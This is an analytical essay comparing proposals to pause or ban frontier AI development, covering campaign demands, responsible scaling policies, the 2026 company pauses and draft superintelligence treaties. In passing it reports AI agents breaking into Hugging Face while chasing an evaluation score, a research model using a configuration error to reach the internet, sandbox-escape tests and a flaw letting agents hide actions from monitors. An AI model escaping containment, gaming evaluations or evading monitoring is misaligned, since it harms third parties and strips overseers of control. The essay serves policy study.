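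In the revised version, PauseAI also calls for a new treaty process that moves quickly, includes the United States and China, and gives no country a veto. A country without a veto can't block a treaty among others, but it can still refuse to sign, so the group needs some way to bring China in. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), the group describes its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI "development", which is broader than training.

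Stop the AI Race has changed its demand more often. In March, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, wanted chief executives to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. For a march planned for June, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked them to commit to pausing. At the July march the demand was a single sentence, which Sloan (2026) quoted with admiration in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. It asked every major laboratory's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". Robin Sloan, a novelist, joined because this march had an objective that somebody could meet, and he would not have joined one against AI in general.

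Even at that march, people described the demand differently. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported the pledge and a demand that companies restrict all new model training. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, the group wanted an international agreement that included China and would pause the training of larger models but let existing systems stay in use.

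The pledge is less simple than Sloan suggests, because "does the same" could mean two things. Suppose three companies sign it. If the phrase means pausing, each has promised to stop once the other two have stopped. They could all keep that promise by stopping together, but also by carrying on, because no company's condition would have been met. If the phrase means making the same commitment, the pause begins when the last company signs. Adding a date would remove the ambiguity.

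By November the group had changed its demand again. On Saturday 14 November, before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with others in some twenty cities. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported that they demanded a treaty between the United States and China prohibiting superintelligence. One protester, Zack M. Davis, explained the demand to Enikos by saying that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States does, China gets ahead. This directly answers Alexander's imaginary opponent. But the treaty would be a ban rather than a pause, even though the crowd was chanting for everyone to slow down.

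| Parameter | PauseAI, February 2025 | Stop the AI Race's pledge, July 2026 | Stop the AI Race's treaty, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training; release needs approval | Frontier model development | Building superintelligence |
| Threshold | 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP or an expected 86% on MMLU | "Frontier", with no figure | AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities |
| Actors | All countries, though single countries should act now | Every major laboratory in the world | The United States and China |
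| Start | At once | When every other major laboratory "credibly does the same" | When the treaty takes effect |
| End | When people can build such systems safely and control them democratically | Not specified | None reported |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspections, energy and financial monitoring, whistleblowers | "Credibly" | None reported |
| Penalty | Not specified | Not specified | None reported |
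| Exemptions | Narrow AI, such as image recognition for cancer | Not specified | None reported |

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes hard caps on computation of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The cap on running matters because a company can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which a training cap alone wouldn't prevent. Aguirre's training limit is a hundred times PauseAI's, so it would allow considerable progress before anyone had to stop.

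### The four projects under each definition

The table is based on three assumptions: the pledge has taken effect, with every other major laboratory credibly pausing; the treaty is in force; and the hospital's model scores 87% on MMLU.

| Project | PauseAI | Pledge | Treaty | Aguirre's caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Stops | Stops | Continues, unless it would produce superintelligence | Continues |
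| Two months of reinforcement learning | Stops | Stops, unless only larger models count | Continues, with the same exception | Continues |
| Release of the finished model | Needs an agency's approval | Unclear | Goes ahead, unless the model is superintelligent | Goes ahead |
| Hospital's fine-tuning | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |

PauseAI's proposal would stop the most projects, including the hospital's, which PauseAI almost certainly wants to allow. The hospital's model is well below the limits on parameters and compute, but its exam score makes it a general AI system whose training needs a guarantee of safety. The exemption for narrow AI doesn't clearly help, because the hospital is using a general model for a narrow job. PauseAI promises in its FAQ that almost all existing AI would remain legal. Raising the exam score threshold wouldn't be enough to keep that promise, because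 the hospital's model is also seventy times the size above which PauseAI suggests new training runs should need an international agency's approval. A drafter could exempt fine-tuning that uses less than a set amount of extra compute, as long as that amount was too small for the company's reinforcement-learning team to use the exemption.

The company would submit the finished model to the agency, which would commission outsiders to test it for dangerous capabilities before allowing its release. If the pause began before the agency existed, nobody could approve the release, and the delay would come from setting up the agency rather than from testing the model.

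Aguirre's caps would let everything continue. The new run is about a thirtieth of his training limit, and the released model would reach his running limit only if a single system used roughly 250,000 of the 2023 chips at once. Someone who thinks the company's next model could be dangerous will find the caps far too permissive. But the hospital could carry on without an exemption, and an inspector would have to watch only the very largest projects.

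The treaty might stop nothing on its first day. It would apply to the company only if someone could show that the new run or the reinforcement learning would produce superintelligence, and the company would deny it. To cover those projects, the negotiators would also have to restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence, as MIRI's proposals do.

Under the pledge, the company must stop its new run on the day the last of its major competitors credibly pauses, and can restart as soon as one of them resumes. If a single major laboratory refuses to sign, none of the others has to pause, and the pledge doesn't define which laboratories count as major.

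## Conditional pauses and the pauses companies have made

An if-then commitment is a promise to stop development, or to add safeguards, once a stated capability or risk appears. Development continues until then, so a company can accept such a commitment far more easily than a demand to stop now. But the commitment is stricter than a requirement to undergo audits or report incidents, because the company must halt work if the capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

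The main examples are responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Under the policy, the company tests its models as they grow and is supposed to have stricter safeguards in place if one reaches a threshold, such as being able to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes defences against theft of the model's parameters and filters that block dangerous answers. In its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

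Under such a policy, the imaginary company about to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go ahead. It would stop only if a test partway through training found a dangerous capability that its safeguards didn't cover.

### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people who want a pause should campaign for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) instead. He disclosed at the start that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

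He argues that researchers can reliably test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, provided they fine-tune it to bring out its full ability, but can't yet reliably test whether it would try. So a company can commit now to stop scaling when its models reach certain capabilities. For models that might be able to take control from people, he says the company's policy should openly leave a gap, which researchers would fill once they had a test of whether developers understand a model's inner workings.

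His next premise is that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so a company may well accept limits on models it hasn't built yet. Once most companies have done so, governments can impose the same terms on the rest. When a company eventually reaches models that might take over, it can continue only if it shows that it understands them. Until then it is blocked, which gives it a strong commercial reason to move its researchers onto the problem.

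Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it. In *We're not ready*, for example, Holden Karnofsky proposed resuming training once it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible catastrophic risk. Hubinger advised pause campaigners to write their condition into an RSP. He thought a permanent stop was unrealistic for the time being, and that even its supporters would do best to campaign for RSPs with thresholds that nobody could meet.

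The two approaches can share an exit condition and still differ completely on whether training should continue until it is met. One reader who was willing to defend the 2023 letter agreed that the right end condition might look like an RSP, but wanted training to stop until such policies had international acceptance. Hubinger would let training continue while people wrote them.

### Vague triggers and revocable promises

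Hubinger's readers doubted that the triggers would work. One pointed out that an RSP takes effect only if testers detect a capability and realise that it is dangerous, and they could fail at either. Hubinger replied that capability testing was "mostly a solved problem in theory" but needed good implementation. Another reader was uneasy about the gaps between tests. At the time, Anthropic tested every three months or after every fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came sooner. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw computation.

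One reader made the more basic complaint that asking for concrete tests too early leads people to measure whatever is easy to measure. The reader compared AI safety to the neuroscience of attention, where researchers record reaction times and brain activity without knowing what attention is. Legislators who saw a model pass many such tests might feel safer than they should. Hubinger thought his openly marked gap dealt with this, since a company would be admitting it had no safety test for the most dangerous models. But the gap also meant nobody could yet say what would end the most important pause.

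Other readers expected companies to break their word. One predicted that when it counted, the labs would reinterpret their policies and continue with the government's backing. Hubinger called this a serious concern and hoped that public scrutiny would prevent it. Another reader suggested asking each lab to commit to a criterion it did not strongly expect to meet. If every lab refused, people would know that RSPs were "a means to avoid pausing". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion of the same dispute, one participant called Anthropic's policy basically an "IOU" on the most important questions. A later review of Anthropic's announcement judged that the policy "neither strictly requires pausing" until the company has sufficient safeguards nor would lead it to do so in practice.

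At the start of 2025, Anthropic still hadn't written its ASL-4 requirements. A reader revisited Hubinger's post and concluded that voluntary RSPs were not pauses done right, though RSPs imposed by international regulation might be. Hubinger fairly replied that government enforcement had always been the second step of his plan.

### Anthropic drops the pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the original commitment: Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic applied this to any model in training that became as capable as one already needing ASL-3 security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about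 to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge. It still includes a promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

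| Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready, and... | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor is close | Pause training until they are | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause training until they are | Delay until Anthropic matches those competitors |
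| a close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause training, or lower the requirements and say so | No promise to delay |

The new version also often lets Anthropic carry on when it is unsure, whereas the old one favoured stopping. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay as the leader only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up.

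Anthropic's main reason concerns the last row of the table. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic hadn't yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also conceded that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. This counts heavily against Hubinger's claim that capability testing was mostly solved. If a company can't tell whether it has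 crossed a threshold, it will also struggle to persuade a government to make every company stop at that threshold.

Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

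Some of Hubinger's plan did work. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But Hubinger needed governments to make developers stop when their frameworks' conditions aren't met, which is a much stronger requirement than publishing the frameworks.

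Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, and that it explained the change openly before the pledge was put to the test. That is more honest than the quiet reinterpretation Hubinger's reader had feared, but it still removed a pledge that outsiders had relied on. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it.

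### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI then paused twice. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while trying to score higher on a cyber-security evaluation. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

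On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to deployment-focused reinforcement learning, the training that prepares its latest models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a pause in "frontier training efforts" and reported that the company had moved resources to safety. OpenAI's announcement named only one kind of reinforcement learning. The company added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run had stayed on hold until 28 August. Neither pause covered pre-training, and OpenAI decided what to stop and when to restart.

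The second pause was shorter but covered more. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying it had halted "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it operate other software. Customers could apparently keep using released products, since OpenAI later described the resumed work as reinforcement learning and "internal inference".

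The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test its safeguards, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring, then restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

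This was a real conditional pause, with a better exit condition than the 2023 letter had. Checking whether agents can escape from a particular system is much easier than showing that future AI will be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But OpenAI set the condition, ran the test and judged the result itself. It reported only that it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a route that is harder to exploit might remain.

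Anthropic's halts were narrower. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which models attempt tasks. Other training could continue, and Anthropic itself decided which environments were risky enough to stop.

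Both of OpenAI's pauses began after its agents had got out, so a policy that relied only on capability test scores might not have triggered them. The pauses also weaken the claim that no company will ever stop unless its rivals do, but only slightly, because a company can stop for eleven days, or even a few weeks, without being overtaken. Anthropic's argument was about a halt that might last until somebody solved a research problem.

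### Stopping if the others stop

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. In 2025, hunger strikers outside AI companies' offices tried to get round this by asking company leaders to commit to stopping if their rivals did. One of the strikers, Trazzi, later campaigned with Stop the AI Race, whose July 2026 pledge sets the same condition. Anthropic's new policy also depends on competitors, but on how safe they are rather than on whether they have stopped.

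On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The total soon passed 1,200. The letter urges the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

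Signing the letter committed nobody to slowing down. "Pace" could mean a halt, a speed limit or a short delay before each new model. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement places the need for pacing "at some point in the future", according to the text Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to" pace development so that society has time to adapt. Neither he nor the company named an event that would show pacing was needed, so their statements lack the trigger that an if-then commitment requires.

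Mowshowitz defended the letter by arguing that companies and governments must lay the groundwork for cooperation in advance, or they will be unable to coordinate or will have to do it by much worse means. The argument is persuasive for the tools needed to verify a pause. The 2023 letter asked for a verifiable pause when nobody had a way to verify one, and a government could start funding the development of those tools without deciding whether it will ever want a pause.

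Amodei went a little further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Embedded evaluators don't slow a company down, but they could tell its rivals whether it had halted work as promised.

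How much outside reviewers can confirm depends on their access. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, the evaluation group METR and safety researchers at Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

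## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

The Future of Life Institute made a similar change a year before Stop the AI Race replaced its demand for a pause with one for a treaty. On 22 October 2025 it published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". One signer said in Asia Times that this was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023". The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures and called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

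The institute contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it thinks could help people solve pressing problems. A ban on superintelligence would leave those tools legal, so people who use a chatbot at work, or who want better software for the army, can sign without giving those tools up. Andrea Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that signers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, also prefers a ban because he argues that slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, since safety researchers and treaty negotiators could use the extra time, but it explains why he rejects the companies' talk of "pacing".

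A ban on superintelligence is harder to define than a pause because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. An inspector can check compliance with a pause by visiting a data centre to see whether a training run has stopped. To write a ban, legislators must describe a system nobody has seen, clearly enough that a company would know when it was about to build one.

Some politicians want both a pause and a ban. In November 2026 the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development" and to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Others treat the two as the same thing. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt calls the Statement's demand a "prohibition", a "moratorium" and a "pause".

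### When the ban could end

The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. There must be "strong public buy-in", and scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". PauseAI would lift its pause on much the same conditions, so the two demands differ mainly in what would have to stop until then.

The Statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus. A drafter would have to decide which scientists count, whether they include employees of the AI companies, and how small a risk counts as safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform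 people at every task. A government eager to proceed could announce that most experts put the risk below 10%, but experts can believe that without agreeing that the project is safe.

The words "will be done" make the condition harder to meet. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would follow it. So their consensus would have to cover how the developer behaves and how well it is supervised, which are not really scientific questions.

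Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the Statement doesn't specify in which countries. In a poll quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, 64% of respondents did not want superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These figures show that the public hasn't bought in so far, but not how many of the 64% would agree once scientists were satisfied, or how many would still object because they feared for their jobs.

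### Defining superintelligence by what it can do

The institute's Statement described superintelligence as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. This defines the banned system by its performance. An official applying the definition needs a list of cognitive tasks, the best human performance on each, and a finished system to test.

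Suppose the imaginary company's next model beats every mathematician, programmer and negotiator but can't run a small shop for a month without going bankrupt. Whether it outperforms people at "essentially all" tasks depends on how many tasks on the list resemble running a shop. The company could also deliberately keep the model weak at a few tasks so that it doesn't meet the definition. If the official decides that the model does meet it, the company will already have built what the law was meant to prevent.

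Some drafters compare the AI system with governments instead of individual people. Alex Sobel's bill, which ControlAI wrote, covers a system that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This test is closer to what campaigners fear, but it may also cover models that nobody calls superintelligent. Miotti, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A British prosecutor could argue that a model with that ability can already circumvent the authorities. The company would reply that people had told the model to break in, but the quoted words of the bill don't require a system to act on its own.

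ControlAI's wording for the data-centre amendment does require this. There, superintelligence means systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI. A model could easily meet the bill's definition and fail the amendment's. The difference matters because the bill would create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports, and a person who could go to prison for building something needs to know beforehand what it is. (The US Senate bill's definitions also mix comparison with humans and power over governments.)

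Katalina, a lawyer who works on AI safety, objects to all such definitions in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). If a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, she argues, nobody will be left to enforce it. This is a little unfair, because the proposals she criticises cover systems that *could* lead to extinction, and a court can act before the harm occurs. But the court would need evidence of what an unfinished system would be able to do, which even its developers often can't predict.

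She also fears that legislators would copy the EU's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring by forbidding companies to sell or use the systems involved. A company can still build such a system internally, and the usual penalty for breaking the ban is a fine. For superintelligence, restricting sale and use or fining the company afterwards would be far too late, since the system might escape during development. Sobel's bill avoids this mistake by covering development as well.

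### Banning the steps that lead there

Katalina wants legislators to prohibit precursors, meaning abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and to hold developers liable whether or not they intended harm. Her examples are autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. Similarly, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. The group's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), submitted to the US government, lists unauthorised replication, breaking out of a restricted environment and autonomous self-improvement.

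Officials can already test for some of these capabilities. For example, evaluators can put a model in a sealed network, give it an opportunity to copy itself onto another machine, and see whether it succeeds. A model that succeeds may still be far from superintelligence, so the law would apply while people could still switch the system off.

Hacking is much harder to ban, because the people who defend a network need the same skills as those who attack it. OpenAI found flaws in its own safeguards this autumn by having AI agents try to escape from them, and a general ban on hacking ability would have outlawed that test. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, makes the same point about biology, arguing that a system that could help design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against it. A legislator could avoid part of the problem by licensing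 the users of such models instead of banning the ability, but that would be a targeted rule.

The law would also need to define "automated AI research", because software has adjusted the settings of training runs for years and few people consider this dangerous. If the law allowed automation as long as a person approved each change, a company could comply by employing someone to approve every change without reviewing it.

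ControlAI would also require companies to show that an AI "will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it". Taken literally, this is impossible, because testers have to run a model to learn what it does. Even with an exemption for supervised tests, companies would need evidence of what a model will do, rather than what it can do, and Evan Hubinger thought researchers couldn't yet produce that. A rule against models *having* forbidden capabilities would be easier to enforce, though it would forbid more models.

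### Limiting chips and computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, restricts the inputs to AI development. It also defines superintelligence by what it could do, as any AI with abilities superhuman enough that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The treaty would presume that any unauthorised training above its limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a particular project met this definition.

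| Activity | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Smaller runs that still exceed 10²² FLOP | Need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Legal without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Legal only in a monitored facility |

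Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to show a new international technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors at the site would check that the developer used only approved training methods. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if the results looked worrying. It could also grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it judged safe, including runs above the main limit.

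Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the hardware limit and move it to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals but some university laboratories. At the useful speed given earlier for a 2023 chip, 16 of them would need about 18 days to do 10²² operations and about five years to do 10²⁴. An illegal run on hidden hardware would therefore be very slow unless the developer secretly linked many small clusters.

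Two of the four imaginary projects would have to stop. The company's new run is thirty times over the limit, and its two months of reinforcement learning are ten times over the limit for existing models. The company could probably release its finished model, because the draft is meant to preserve access to existing AI. The hospital could fine-tune its 70-billion-parameter model on up to about 24 billion tokens of text without permission, which is more than it would need for patients' notes.

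The draft's main limit on training compute is a tenth of PauseAI's threshold and a thousandth of Anthony Aguirre's. A ban on superintelligence enforced this way would stop more of today's frontier training than most proposals that openly ask for a pause. The draft sets the limit slightly below the level of leading 2025 models because nobody knows where the danger begins. It also restricts research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and training spread across many sites, so that technical progress doesn't weaken the limit.

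A limit based on compute can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A large weather model could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without being able to threaten anyone, and its developers would need an exemption. A small model trained with a much better method could be dangerous at 10²¹ FLOP, and no inspector would check it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They use computation as "an available proxy" because developers can't reliably predict what a model will do before they train it.

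MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, published in May, keeps the same thresholds. Its first article forbids signatories to develop superintelligence or allow others to do so within their borders, and is modeled on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Unlike the NPT, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, the MIRI draft would not let any country have superintelligence. It would also have to work much better than the NPT, because MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. MIRI's draft therefore allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on a facility where someone is trying to build a superintelligence. A signatory could still leave the treaty with 12 months' notice.

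The draft also shows how much a legislator would need to add to the Statement's two conditions. It suggests that the ban might end once researchers had spent years successfully solving AI control problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. But the United States and China would both have to approve any fundamental change, so either could keep the ban in force even after scientists and the public were satisfied.

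### Too vague, or too powerful?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any version of the policy precise enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition could determine when a model had become superintelligent. Raus expects a ban to stop all improvement of AI models, and would rather apply existing laws on fraud, hacking and privacy, with narrow changes where they fall short. British ministers have a similar preference. In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the definition was still under debate, according to Westminster Brief. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that by September the government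 was "exploring" targeted action on national security risks.

Defenders can answer that legislators often ban things by purpose. A 1995 protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and the treaty banning landmines also defines them partly by design. But unlike someone who builds a blinding laser and knows what it is for, an AI company could produce superintelligence without intending to. It could also change how it describes its work. Miotti quotes Sam Altman as calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. A ban on deliberate development would give OpenAI a strong reason to drop the phrase and continue the research.

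Bans on a measurable proxy have worked better. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons instead of defining which warheads were too destructive. Katalina cites similar figures, such as the 8 kg of plutonium that inspectors treat as a significant quantity. Her comparison is loose, because that figure is the amount of missing material inspectors must be able to detect, and countries may legally hold far more under safeguards. But it supports the idea that a number can make a general prohibition enforceable without defining the catastrophe itself.

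Lawmakers can also add details later. The NPT left inspection arrangements to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, which Katalina quotes, TsviBT asked whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is really a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Katalina replied that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects companies to work right up to any unclear boundary, as they do with tax law. Her argument is a good reason to make the final rule precise, but a parliament could still pass a general prohibition first, provided that the precise limits take effect before anyone gets close to superintelligence.

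The objection about state power is harder to answer, because it gets stronger as the ban becomes more precise. To enforce the MIRI draft, governments would have to track down chips, inspect private code and training data, and interview researchers about their work. The research restrictions might apply to tens of thousands of people. A British university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from American and Chinese officials.

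Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse some of these powers. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as protections. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That comparison will convince only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Those who doubt it will see a ban that is certain to expand state power but protects against a system that may never exist.

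An outcome definition can therefore state the purpose of a ban and give a regulator its mandate, but it can't define the offence on its own. Precursor rules work well enough for abilities that officials can test safely in isolation, such as self-replication, but poorly for hacking or automated research. Of the rules discussed here, the compute and chip limits are the only complete one that a company could apply before starting a training run. Raus is largely right about their effect on frontier models. Miotti promises that AI development for defence and competitiveness would continue under a ban. Under the MIRI draft, the military could keep using existing models and seek exemptions for specialised ones, but companies would have to stop training more powerful general models.

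## Targeted asks and what they have won

Critics of a superintelligence ban often say they prefer narrow rules. American states have passed several since 2025, so such rules now have a track record.

A targeted ask specifies a duty, who must perform it, and an act that an outsider can check. "AI companies should be more open" is too vague on all three. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model, so an official can check the company's website that day.

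### The main kinds

Transparency reports address the problem of a company that knows about a danger and keeps quiet. Experts who advised California compared this to tobacco firms hiding what they knew about lung cancer, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An inspector can easily confirm that a report exists and has the required headings, but will struggle to judge its quality. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements but sets no standard for the assessments.

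Incident reports are meant to stop the same accident from happening at one company after another. SB 53 allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody may be about to die or suffer serious injury. An inspector would check this by comparing the date of the report with the company's own logs. The definition of an incident is narrow. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had no duty to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone.

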